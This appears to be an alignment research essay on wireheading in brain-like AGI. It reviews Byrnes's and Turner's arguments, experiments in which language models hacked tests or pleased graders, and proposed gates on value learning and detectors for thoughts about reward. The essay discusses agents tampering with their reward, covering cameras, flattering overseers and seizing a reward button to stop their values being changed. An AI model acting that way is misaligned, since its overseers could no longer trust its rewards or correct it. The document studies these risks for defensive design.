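Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong desires for reward. An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong wireheading drive cares about nothing else. He compares the drive for reward to hedonism in people, though only very roughly, because the relation between felt pleasure and the brain's reward signal is complicated. Nearly everyone wants to feel good but also cares at least a little about something else, so people have the weak drive but not the strong one.

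Byrnes considers a strong drive for reward trivially easy to avoid, because credit assignment only has to make something else attractive once for the agent to care about something besides reward. A weak drive is much harder to avoid. Favourable timing and priors might shrink it, but Byrnes presumes that removing it altogether would take special techniques, such as finding the reward concept inside the world-model and locking its value at neutral.

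The reassurance about strong drives is weaker than it sounds. An agent with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 10$ still cares about its task, so it has no strong drive in the sense of caring about nothing else, but it would abandon the task whenever the task got in the way of reward. Elsewhere Byrnes describes a strong drive as a willingness to do anything for reward. That description comes closer to what makes an agent dangerous, and having a single other desire would not rule out such a willingness.

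A weak drive can also grow by leading the agent to an experience that strengthens it. Suppose $w_2$ is only 0.1, and the agent must choose between two equally good ways of doing its task, one of which involves tampering. It rates the honest method at 1 and the other at 1.1, so it tampers. If a reward of 10 follows, the error is 8.9 and $w_2$ rises to 1.88. Byrnes mentions that an agent with a weak drive could also deliberately modify itself to have a strong one. He also hopes that an agent with several competing desires could be made safer by building it to act cautiously when those desires conflict.

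### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the best-known case that trained agents generally do not come to want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without finishing its task to finishing its task without reward. He doubts that training produces such agents by default, for much the same reason as Byrnes. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI is thinking about trash when it gets the reward, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. When the AI later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because its past rewards strengthened thoughts about trash, not the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would retrain it to care about buttons, and then nobody would pick up the trash.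 His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the AI might still take control of the button to stop other people from changing its values.

Turner describes how a reward optimizer could form. If someone eats pizza while thinking that it will activate her reward circuitry, the reward also reinforces that thought, and she becomes a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

People who expect capable agents to pursue reward often argue that training favours whatever earns the most reward, and that an agent aiming directly at reward should earn more than one aiming at anything else. Turner answers that if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for genetic fitness, but people do not try to maximise it. He also rejects an appeal to theorems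 that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Those theorems hold only if the agent explores exhaustively, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

These replies refute the claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but they do less to show that it is unlikely. The comparison with red objects works as long as reward and goal always go together. When a faulty reward function separates them, an agent that follows the reward does better in training than one that follows the goal, as in the version of the two-concept example where $w_2$ went to 1.

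Turner and Byrnes also disagree less than the title of Turner's essay suggests. Turner expects intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values around reward, which is close to Byrnes's weak drive. In a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't require it to plan with a world-model. Critics have replied that this class is narrow and largely obsolete, and that it excludes both people and language models. It also excludes Byrnes's brain-like agent, though Byrnes had already reached a similar conclusion about that agent through his own argument.

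Turner returned to the question after language models became notorious for cheating on tests. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he argues that nearly all of this cheating is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program, rather than an attempt to raise a number for its own sake. He cites the 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which, by his count, a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

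But Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he had assumed that an agent would form other values long before it knew anything about reward, as children come to value their friends before they hear of dopamine. Language models, however, have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. "Finders keepers" protects whichever concept predicts the reward first, which in a language model could be the concept of reward. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

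His view fell between those of two commenters on the later essay. One thought that models like o3 want to count as having solved the task, and will tamper with tests to do so, but would not short-circuit their own reward if they could. The other found it quite plausible that an AI would care about literal reward, and suspected that many people would wirehead if they had a reliable way to. A third commenter questioned whether the distinction matters, since a deployed model presumably has no reward signal to overwrite. That is a fair point about a chatbot whose training has ended, but it would not apply to a brain-like agent, which receives reward for as long as it runs.

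Good performance cannot settle the dispute, because a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues note. A model that writes about wanting reward may also only mean that it wants to do well. The useful evidence comes from cases where the behaviour that earns the most reward differs from the intended behaviour.

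Their experiment with o3 and the broken promise is such a case. The late snapshot's choice depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early snapshot's did. This is evidence against the view that training leaves models indifferent to what gets rewarded. It does not refute Turner's prediction, though, because the counterexample he asks for is a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself, and these models only tried to please the grader.

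### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

If credit goes to whatever thought is active, rewarding good behaviour could strengthen a bad thought that happened to accompany it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested something close to this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with some tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise, it hacked 28% of the time.

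The researchers then built a training set without any hacks. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept honest ones, and inspected the results by hand, where they found two or three hacks that an automated judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with some written reasoning followed by an honest program. They trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed, so that it learned to reason the same way without being told to pass the tests.

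On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A copy that trained on its own honest answers with the instruction left in place hacked less often than the original. The increase therefore probably came from the reasoning in the training examples, not from the honest programs alone. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. In one example, the model noticed that a test expected the wrong answer and considered adding a workaround, but wrote the correct function.

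The effect varied between models. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started out hacking at high rates, hacked less. But in every case, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in, so the whole effect probably didn't come from hidden quirks in GPT-4o-mini's writing that only the same model could pick up.

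Nobody trained a model on the honest programs without the reasoning, which would be the most informative control because it would show whether the reasoning causes the effect. Several commenters expected most of the increase to disappear without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that the experiment would be worth trying. The researchers also tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

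The result is at best suggestive about brain-like agents. The model was trained by supervised imitation, not reinforcement learning, so there was no reward and no reward prediction error. The suspect reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to reproduce. One commenter pointed out that strengthening a written line of reasoning is different from strengthening the internal computation that produced it, and the experiment tests only the effect of strengthening the written reasoning. Byrnes's account concerns thoughts that the agent never writes down.

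The experiment weakens the idea that designers could prevent bad motives by rewarding only good behaviour. Every program in the training set was honest, and the model still learned to cheat more. This favours a rule based on what an agent is thinking over one based only on what it does. But half of the examples never mentioned the tests, and a thought about passing a test is not necessarily a thought about reward. A rule that suspended learning only during thoughts about reward might therefore have allowed most of this training.

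## How value updates would be suspended

Byrnes gives the example of an agent that thinks, "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem." He would count it as a bad update if credit assignment made that thought more attractive, and he says designers need to work out how to prevent such updates.

However, the update is an improvement by one common standard, inner alignment. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes divides the problem into two parts when designers try to give an agent the motives they intended. Outer alignment means the reward function gives high rewards for what the designers want and low rewards for what they don't. Inner alignment means the value function rates each plan by the reward it would actually bring. Hacking into the Steering Subsystem would bring a great deal of reward, so learning to value hacking improves the agent's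 inner alignment, and suspending the update deliberately leaves an error in the value function.

Designers can't do without value updates, because a value function that starts out random is useless until rewards have shaped it. Byrnes calls this a catch-22, because the value function has to move towards the reward function, but if it fully matches the reward function, the agent will want to wirehead. One reader of his series would let the two match anyway, and considers wireheading a smaller risk than an agent whose values don't match a carefully chosen reward function. That choice would require a flawless reward function, which Byrnes doubts anyone can write.

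### Isolating the reward concept

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares value learning to a demon in the agent's head that edits her desires to match her rewards, without understanding what those desires mean. Most published proposals in effect restrict what value learning can edit, or when.

The most direct one appears in the same essay. Engineers would use transparency tools, which read what the inside of a trained network represents, to find the reward signal in the agent's world-model and lock its desirability to "neutral". In the example with two concepts, this means holding $w_2$ at 0 permanently. Byrnes describes the idea in half a sentence, qualifies it with "somehow", and lists it among several measures that designers will probably want. He also mentions that engineers could use the same tools to make a concept attractive. For instance, they might find the agent's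 concept of the demon carrying on undisturbed and set its desirability very high, so that the agent would want to leave its own learning process alone.

Byrnes has also vaguely imagined disconnecting the reward concept from every Thought Assessor. An early version of this idea referred to the concept of reward prediction error or of feeling good, but he later replaced "reward prediction error" with "reward". Disconnecting the concept would go further than locking its desirability at neutral. Suppose one Thought Assessor predicts praise, and the Steering Subsystem favours thoughts that seem likely to lead to praise. If people often praise the agent while it is thinking about its reward, that Thought Assessor could learn to respond to the reward concept. The concept would then become attractive because it predicts praise, even with its own desirability locked. Disconnecting it from every Thought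 Assessor would prevent this.

The reader who quoted the passage suggested an easier measure, never giving the world-model the reward signal as an input. People are aware of something like their own reward, presumably because of a connection in the brain that an engineer could leave out of an agent. An agent with no concept of reward could not want it. The reader called this a "hacky patch" and did not recommend relying on it, because the agent might look into its own running program and find the number there. An agent that reads could also learn about reward from a textbook, as language models do. The reader preferred to have engineers write the value function by hand, which would avoid the problem because the agent would no longer learn its desires from reward.

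All these measures single out one concept and treat it the same way at all times. They would not stop an agent from coming to want something closely associated with reward, such as the computer terminal where it once changed its reward. To prevent that, the restriction has to cover everything the agent might learn to want at a given moment.

### Pausing according to the situation

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* proposes, more broadly, preventing or limiting some value updates in some situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion already works partly this way, and he explains why with a thought experiment.

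Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button. Pressing it will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien he will never meet and save 100,000 people from contracting HIV, so he presses it. The offers get worse every day until, on the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody would ever find out. Byrnes compares himself with an artificial agent in a laboratory that earns reward by breaking small rules without getting caught. Because the agent keeps earning reward this way, it comes to like breaking rules and moves on to worse things.

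He says the difference is that merely thinking about the suffering aliens is unpleasant for him. This needs explaining because the brainstem detects other people by cues such as faces and voices, which these aliens lack. Byrnes suggests that the brain also trains a second detector to recognise thoughts about other people. This detector learns only while the hardwired cues show that somebody is there. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it can still respond to a thought about somebody far away. If it kept learning during such thoughts, the lack of any face or voice would gradually train it to stop responding to people who are absent.

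This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. A commenter thought at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that dependence on others and fear of punishment explain more of people's good behaviour than social instincts do. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that such a motive is possible. The example also differs from a gate on thoughts about reward in two ways. The senses control whether the detector learns, whereas the gate would have to respond to a thought. The pause also protects a detector that feeds into the reward function, not the value function itself.

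No published proposal appears to state the complete rule that value updates pause whenever the agent is thinking about its own reward. This rule is a special case of what Byrnes describes, with the content of the thought as the situation that triggers the pause.

Designers who could recognise when an agent is thinking about its reward system might prefer to punish those thoughts rather than suspend learning. Byrnes calls a reward function "non-behaviorist" if it depends partly on what the agent is thinking, and he believes agents trained without one will end up badly misaligned. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* mentions an interpretability system that would examine the agent's thoughts and influence its rewards directly. Byrnes has also suggested a Thought Assessor trained to recognise plans that leave the agent's learning process, code and motivation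 alone, so that those plans are judged more favourably.

Punishment would make the agent dislike the idea of tampering, while a gate would leave it indifferent. But a large enough reward can outweigh the punishment. Suppose every thought about reward reduces the agent's reward by 1, and accidental tampering yields 10. The net reward is still 9, so with a learning rate of 0.2, $w_2$ rises from 0 to 1.8. If the tampering overwrites the final reward signal, it also removes the penalty. A gate that closes completely prevents the update however large the reward is.

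### The gated rule

A learning gate adds one factor to the ordinary rule for updating a weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\, g(z)\, \delta\, e_i$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the reward prediction error. The number $g(z)$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the agent's current thought, $z$. When the thought has nothing to do with reward, $g(z)$ is 1 and learning goes on as usual. When $g(z)$ is 0, the weights don't change, but the agent still receives the reward and its world-model still learns from what happened. The eligibility trace $e_i$ records how recently concept $i$ was active. In the two-concept example it was $x_i$, because only a concept active at the moment of the reward could gain or lose value.

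Such a gate can take several forms. A hard stop sets $g(z)$ to 0 during any thought about reward, and damping sets it to a small value, such as 0.1. A mask blocks updates to the reward concept but allows them for everything else in the thought. A block on upward updates lets a thought about reward lose value but not gain it. Engineers could also delay the updates until a person has reviewed them.

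The table compares the first four proposals in three situations, using invented numbers and a learning rate of 0.2 throughout. In the column on learning the task, both weights start at 0, the agent always has both the task and its reward in mind, and the task earns 1 each time. In the column on tampering, the agent starts with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ and receives an accidental reward of 10 while thinking only about reward. In the last column, the agent starts with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, so it values reward too highly. It then does the task once with both concepts in mind and receives a reward of 1.

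| Rule | Learning the task: final $w_1$, $w_2$ | Tampering once: new $w_2$ | Valuing reward too highly: new $w_1$, $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Hard stop | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Damping to a tenth | 0.5, 0.5, but much later | 0.2 | 0.99, 0.49 |
| Mask, with $w_2$ reset to 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Block on upward updates | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9, 0.4 |

Under a hard stop, an agent that is always thinking about its reward never learns to value its task, because the gate never opens. If it sometimes does the task without thinking about reward, those occasions are enough to bring $w_1$ to 1, and $w_2$ stays at 0.

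This works only if the occasions when updates are allowed are typical. In the earlier example, a faulty reward function rewards some completed tasks and not others, and the agent thinks about reward only when it expects to get it. A hard stop would discard every rewarded task and keep every unrewarded one, so the agent would conclude that its task is worth nothing. Real agents might well show a milder version of this bias, since it is natural to think about a large reward when one is likely.

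**Damping.** With $g(z)$ at 0.1, one accidental act of tampering raises $w_2$ to only 0.2, which leaves the task much more attractive than reward. After six, $w_2$ is about 1.14 and reward is more attractive than the task. $w_2$ then continues towards 10, as it would without a gate. Damping therefore gives somebody more time to notice the tampering. It also allows the downward correction that a hard stop prevents, but slows it.

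A ceiling on how strong other desires can become would do more than a slower rate of value learning. Byrnes describes such a ceiling as part of a different plan, in which engineers find a concept such as human flourishing in the agent's world-model and turn it into a very strong desire by hand. He says that altering value learning so that this desire never fades and no other becomes comparably strong would be more realistic than switching it off afterwards. He has grown more pessimistic about the plan since he published it in 2023, but the ceiling doesn't depend on it. If $w_2$ can never exceed 0.2, an agent with $w_1 = 1$ will not abandon its task for the sake of reward. It may still tamper when it has two equally good ways to do the task and one of them brings extra reward.

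The **mask** sets $g$ to 0 for the reward concept and 1 for all other concepts, which is the same as locking the reward concept at neutral. It gives the best results in the table because the agent learns to value its task at full speed and never learns to value reward.

The table omits the agent's other concepts. Suppose the agent tampers by typing at a terminal, and give the concept of the terminal a weight $w_3$ that starts at 0. Without a gate, the terminal and the reward concept share the credit for a reward of 10, and after many repetitions each has a weight of 5. With the mask, all the credit goes to the terminal, so $w_3$ approaches 10. The agent then has no desire for reward, but it wants to type at the terminal twice as much as it would have without the mask. A hard stop would have kept $w_3$ at 0, provided the agent was thinking about reward as it typed.

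A **block on upward updates** lets the value of a thought about reward fall but never rise. Unlike a hard stop, it doesn't freeze existing overestimates, and it corrects the excess in the last column of the table. But most rewards vary from one occasion to the next, so a rule that learns only from disappointments will steadily lower the values it is supposed to protect.

Suppose the task gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the average reward is 1. The agent has both concepts in mind and starts with the correct total, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. When it earns 2, the error is +1 and the gate blocks the update. When it earns 0, the error is −1 and both weights fall by 0.2, which lowers the total to 0.6. The next reward of 0 lowers the total to 0.36. No later reward can raise it, so it falls toward 0, the lowest possible reward, with $w_1$ approaching 0.5 and $w_2$ approaching −0.5.

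If the agent also does the task without thinking about reward, those occasions pull $w_1$ back to an average of about 1. The total is then too high again whenever the agent does think about reward, so $w_2$ keeps falling until it is around −1 or lower. The agent learns to dislike thinking about its reward, although those thoughts never made anything worse. Damping upward and downward updates equally would avoid this, since the good and bad surprises would still cancel.

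Engineers could build a button to pause, inspect and roll back value updates after the learning algorithm has calculated them but before they take effect. A footnote in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* imagines that an advanced AI might build itself such a button to protect its own desires. People already do something cruder, as when Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that smoking can't change what he wants. With the button, engineers reviewing the accident with the terminal would find a proposed increase of 2 in the weight of the reward concept and could delete it.

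If the engineers released approved updates all at once, the agent could overestimate its reward. Suppose the agent does its task ten times with both concepts in mind, starting from weights of 0, while the updates wait in a queue. The value function doesn't change during this time, so it predicts 0 and the error is 1 on every attempt. Each update would therefore add 0.2 to both weights. If the engineers approve all ten at once, both weights jump to 2, and the agent then expects 4 from a task that earns 1. To prevent this, the system should store the experiences and recalculate each error when it releases the update.

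Speed also limits human review. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* predicts that an advanced agent will need many reward signals per second just to guide its thinking, far too many for anyone to read. It also predicts that real feedback, such as a human judgement, will be rare and hard to obtain. A reviewer could perhaps keep up with the updates that follow real feedback, or with the few that a detector flags as being about reward, but would still have to know what the affected concepts mean.

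### Credit that arrives late

A gate that closes at the right moment can still let value through to the reward concept afterwards, by way of the eligibility trace. At each step the old trace fades and any active concept adds to its own:

$$e_i \leftarrow \gamma \lambda\, e_i + x_i$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the trace fades, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor from the value function.

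As an illustration, take $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and a learning rate of 0.1, with all weights at 0. The agent thinks about its reward, which sets the trace of the reward concept to 1. The gate closes, but there is nothing for it to block, because no reward has arrived yet. The agent then turns its attention to a cable, and the gate opens. Two steps after the thought about reward, the trace has faded to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and a reward of 10 arrives. The gate is open, the error is 10, and the weight of the reward concept rises by

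$$0.1 \times 10 \times 0.64 = 0.64.$$

In some parts of the brain, the delay can be much longer. People and animals that become nauseous acquire an aversion to whatever they tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites research in which neurons that represent tastes stay in a flagged state for several hours after they have been active. If an artificial agent had traces that long, it could still assign credit to a thought about reward several hours after having it.

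The remedy is to apply the gate when a concept enters the trace as well:

$$e_i \leftarrow \gamma \lambda\, e_i + g(z)\, x_i$$

If $g(z)$ is 0 while the agent thinks about reward, the reward concept's trace stays at 0, so the concept's value does not change when the reward arrives.

Once the gate controls entry to the trace, engineers have to decide whether it should also block updates when the reward arrives. They might not want it to, as the example of the woman tasting the cake shows. She thinks about the cake, takes a bite, and thinks, "That felt wonderful," as the pleasure arrives. If the gate treats this as a thought about reward and blocks the whole update, she will not learn to like the cake. If it controls only entry to the trace, the thought about pleasure gets no credit, but the thought about the cake, already in the trace, gets its usual share.

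But the same leniency would help a tampering agent. Suppose the agent sits down at a terminal, then thinks about its reward, and is still thinking about it when the reward of 10 arrives. If it was thinking about the terminal two steps before the reward, the terminal's value rises by 0.64, and the agent will be more inclined to sit down there next time. Blocking the update as well would prevent this, but only if the agent is still thinking about reward when the reward arrives. Otherwise the terminal still gets credit. Preventing that would require the gate to erase the entire trace whenever it closes, which would also remove credit for any honest work the agent had just done.

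Value can also reach the reward concept when no reward arrives, because temporal-difference learning passes value back from each thought to the one before it. Suppose the terminal has a weight of 2, and the agent goes from thinking about reward to thinking about the terminal. The agent's predicted value rises by 2, so the reward concept gains $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ if the gate depends only on the new thought. A gate on entry to the trace prevents this too, because it depends on the thought that would get the credit.

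Learning can also happen long after the event. Byrnes believes that credit assignment in people continues while they remember things, and many reinforcement-learning programs store old experiences and train on them repeatedly. These programs would have to store the gate's setting with each experience. Otherwise, an agent that received a large reward while thinking about reward could learn nothing from it at the time, but learn from it fully later, when the program replays the experience with the gate open.

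### Why not stop all value updates on a fixed date?

Stopping all value learning after a set time would be much simpler than any of these gates. It would not require detecting thoughts about reward, and no credit could pass through a trace after the final update. If an agent discovered how to tamper with its reward the week after learning stopped, it would receive its 10 points, but they would not make it want to tamper more.

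Machine-learning engineers use a similar technique, called early stopping, when they train a model on a limited set of examples. The early updates tend to capture the real pattern in the data and the later ones fit accidental details, so the engineers stop in between. The hope is that updates to an agent's desires will follow the same order, capturing what the designers intended before they pick up the flaws in the reward function. Wentworth made a similar suggestion in 2020, that a model of human values might be simpler for an agent to learn than the details of how people collected its training data. He proposed adding noise rather than stopping early, but for a similar purpose.

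Byrnes doubts that the intended desire is always the simpler one. In his example, an agent that should learn not to mislead people might instead learn to avoid getting caught misleading them. Both desires require the agent to keep track of what another person believes, so neither seems simpler. He is fairly sure that the agent would learn the bad version first, because people show annoyance when they catch the agent misleading them, and the reward depends on that reaction. If the first update already favors the wrong desire, there is no good time to suspend updates.

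The example with two concepts has the same problem. When the agent always has both its task and its reward in mind, the two weights rise together from the first reward, so it never values its task without valuing reward just as much. If it later does the task many times, sometimes with reward in mind and sometimes without, $w_1$ goes to 1 and $w_2$ returns to 0. Stopping the updates early would then preserve a mistake that further learning would have removed.

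A single stopping date also has to suit every desire. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that Byrnes's two terms suggest there is a right amount of updating between too much and too little, when an agent can have both problems at the same time. When updates stop, the agent may already have learned to exploit a flaw in how people score its reports, but still have no settled attitude towards lying to a stranger. Stopping earlier would make the second problem worse, and stopping later would make the first worse.

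Byrnes makes the same objection to other standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. He also sets aside a penalty that developers commonly use when training language models on human feedback, which discourages a model from straying too far from behaviour that people have already approved. Unlike suspension, which limits changes in what an agent wants, this penalty limits changes in behaviour. It would therefore also discourage plans that nobody has thought of before, which he expects a useful advanced agent to carry out.

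Byrnes has considered a complete freeze. In one of his tentative plans, an agent watches videos that people have labelled to show, for example, who is being helpful and who is deceiving whom. Its Thought Assessors learn from the labels, and when the agent is ready to work, the engineers set all the error signals to zero. Byrnes was unsure whether this would work. The agent's concepts would change as it kept learning about the world after the freeze, so he thought it might occasionally have to watch more labelled videos.

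## Whether thoughts about reward can be detected

A learning gate needs a detector that recognises when the agent is thinking about its reward. This is hard to build because a learned world-model has no labels. Byrnes compares its contents to a vast number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Some of these patterns stand for the agent's own reward, but engineers don't know which ones. The human brain has to solve a similar problem, and the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls it a symbol grounding problem. An insult sets off an innate reaction, so innate circuits must somehow recognise the idea of an insult, even though each brain learns that idea for itself.

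### What counts as a thought about reward

Engineers also have to decide what the detector should look for. Suppose an overseer watches through a robot's camera and scores its cleaning, and a program turns her scores into a reward signal stored in memory. The robot's world-model might include the stored number, the program, the camera, the overseer's approval and some vague notion of things going well. Any of these could serve as its concept of reward, and a thought about one will often bring up the others.

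A narrow definition of the reward system would include only the number in memory and the program that produces it. The robot could then learn to value covering its camera, because the thought of covering the camera involves neither. Likewise, a gate that responded only to thoughts about the wire behind the red button would not stop Byrnes's agent from coming to want the button.

A broad definition of thoughts about reward would cover thoughts about anything that leads to reward. Taken literally, it would stop all learning, since cleaning the floor leads to reward too. A narrower definition might cover the camera and the overseer's opinion but not the floor. Then if the overseer complains that the robot missed a corner, the robot thinks about her complaint, the gate closes, and the low score has no effect on what the robot wants. Byrnes expects real human feedback to be scarce, so discarding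 it would be a serious loss.

The table applies the narrow definition and the milder broad one to five thoughts the robot might have.

| Thought | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Should learning stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the number that holds its reward | Stops | Stops | Yes |
| Covering the camera with a photograph of a clean floor | Continues | Stops | Yes |
| Flattering the overseer to get a better score | Continues | Stops | Yes |
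| Cleaning the corner that the overseer complained about | Continues | Stops | No |
| Asking the overseer which rooms matter most to her | Continues | Stops | No |

One definition is that learning should stop when the robot expects its reward to rise for some reason other than cleaning well. This gives the right result for every row, but the detector needs a standard for cleaning well to apply it. If engineers could specify that standard precisely, they could put it in the reward function and would have much less need for a gate. A rough standard might still be enough for a detector, because covering a camera is clearly not cleaning well.

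### Four possible detectors

One way to detect thoughts about reward in a brain-like agent would be to add a Thought Assessor for them. Such an agent already has Thought Assessors that each estimate one fixed property of the current thought, such as how likely it is to lead to a sweet taste. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", because engineers learn about a few properties chosen in advance but get no general understanding of what the agent is thinking.

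A detector for thoughts about reward would be easier to add than to train. A Thought Assessor learns by comparing its output with a supervisory signal, which for sweetness comes from the tongue. Using the reward itself as the signal, the obvious choice, would train the detector to predict which thoughts lead to reward, as the value function already does. The detector would then respond to thoughts of cake, and the gate would suspend reward learning whenever the agent thought about anything it had good reason to like.

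Another option is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). Engineers collect activations while the network processes labeled examples, then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The labels can come from people, from another model, or from the experiment itself, if the engineers designed certain examples to make the network think about reward.

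A learned feature dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns these features without labels, so it could pick up a concept of reward that nobody had thought to look for. Engineers still have to work out which features are about reward, either by checking what activates them or by training a classifier on them. This requires labels, but fewer of them, or only after the features have been learned.

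If a system reasons in words, a person or another model can read its reasoning. This requires no training labels because the words already have shared meanings, although somebody still has to tell the reader what to look for. But training that rewards or penalises what a model writes can make its written reasoning less informative. A brain-like agent might also do most of its thinking without writing anything down.

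In a 2026 essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers where labels could come from in a related case. He wants a brain-like agent's concepts of human emotions to be recognisable from outside the world-model. Engineers could copy the brain's own method, write that part of the world-model by hand, or let the agent learn about emotions by watching people and then find and label the concepts it has formed. Byrnes leans towards the last option. He suspects that writing the concepts by hand makes no sense, because the difficulty lies in how each one connects to everything else.

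Engineers know exactly where their program computes reward, but that doesn't necessarily make the concept of reward easier to write by hand than other concepts, because they still need to know how the agent represents it. The agent may think of its reward as the green light on a server rack that comes on when things go well.

### How the brain might recognise a person who isn't there

Byrnes's account of compassion contains the most detailed model of a detector like this. The detector learns to recognise thoughts about other people, but it learns only while people are present.

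*Reward Function Design*, another essay by Byrnes, uses the example of spiders to explain the need for such a detector. The genome can build a circuit that responds to the sight of a large spider, but not one that responds to a spider somebody says is under the bed, because nothing the person sees or hears directly reveals it. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, a person could end the unpleasantness by closing their eyes. The brain therefore needs a learned detector that feeds into the reward function and produces a real reaction to the mere idea of a spider.

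*Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how the brain could train a detector for thoughts about a particular subject, such as spiders. A crude hardwired circuit reacts to anything shaped and moving like a spider, so it will react to a centipede and may miss a spider that sits still. A second, learned circuit learns to predict the first one's reaction from the person's current thought. It eventually responds to the word "spider", to cobwebs and to a particular corner of the basement.

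What the predictor learns depends on what the person is thinking when the circuit reacts. Attention has to shift before the learning happens, as in Byrnes's example of the punch in the back. He proposes that a reflex pulls the person's eyes and attention to the spider, so that the predictor doesn't associate the reaction with whatever they were daydreaming about.

The predictor's learning rate is also zero unless the person is attending to what they see. While they are, it learns both when a spider is in view and when none is. The examples without a spider matter because a predictor that learned only from spiders could eliminate its errors by responding to everything. Byrnes's shorter account of the detector for people, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, leaves out these negative examples.

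Byrnes is confident about the hardwired circuits and the predictors. He is fairly comfortable with the part about attention and learning rates, although he doesn't know how the brain would set a learning rate to zero. He calls the specific circuits for compassion speculative.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he also says he had overstated the connection between pausing updates and being kind. He now thinks he refuses to destroy the planet of aliens because his reward function responds to his beliefs about how the aliens feel. Pausing updates by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The example therefore supports the claim that a detector trained on direct evidence can keep working when that evidence is absent, but it doesn't show that a gate would give an agent good motives.

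His account also suggests how a reward detector could go wrong. He imagines having a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor learns that conversations with her are stressful for him. Another, trained on his own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe seems stressed, because he thinks about her feelings using the same concepts as for his own. A separate signal indicates that he is thinking about another person, which lets his brain distinguish her stress from his.

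A detector trained on an agent's own reward might also respond when the agent thinks about a person enjoying something. Without a separate signal for whose pleasure it is, the agent would stop learning from reward just when it could be learning to care about that person.

### What would take the place of a face

A face is useful evidence because a simple circuit can detect it and because a person who sees one is usually thinking about somebody. No obvious cue like this exists for thoughts about reward. Engineers would need events that they can verify from outside the agent and that reliably make it think about its reward.

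Designers could train a detector for thoughts about reward by showing the agent a log of its own rewards and asking questions about it, so that the agent has to pay attention. At other times they would show it a weather log and ask similar questions. The detector would learn only during these sessions, with a label of 1 for the reward log and 0 for the weather log. The rest of the time, it would keep responding to the agent's thoughts without learning from them.

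The detector should stop learning between sessions. Suppose the agent thinks about its reward 100 times, but is reading the log on only 5 of those occasions. If the detector learned from all 100, with a label of 0 whenever the log was absent, its output for the reward concept would settle at around 0.05, so a gate that closes when the output exceeds 0.5 would never close. If the detector learns only during the sessions, its output for that concept can stay near 1.

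The detector may also learn to respond to whatever else is present during a session. In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says that if a spider once jumps out of an exercise bike, the predictor learns to treat exercise bikes as weak evidence of spiders. If the agent always reads its reward log at the same terminal, the detector could give the terminal and the reward concept a weight of 0.5 each. A plan to tamper from somewhere else would then score only 0.5 and fail to close the gate. Also showing the agent the weather log on that terminal would fix this, because the terminal's weight would fall towards 0 and the reward concept's would rise towards 1. But engineers would need a similar control for everything else that tends to appear with the reward log, such as columns of figures, the word "score" or the engineers.

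Reading about one's reward is also different from planning to change it. Engineers could get more relevant examples by letting the agent tamper with its reward in a closed test environment, with all value updates switched off. The agent wouldn't come to want to tamper, but its world-model would learn how.

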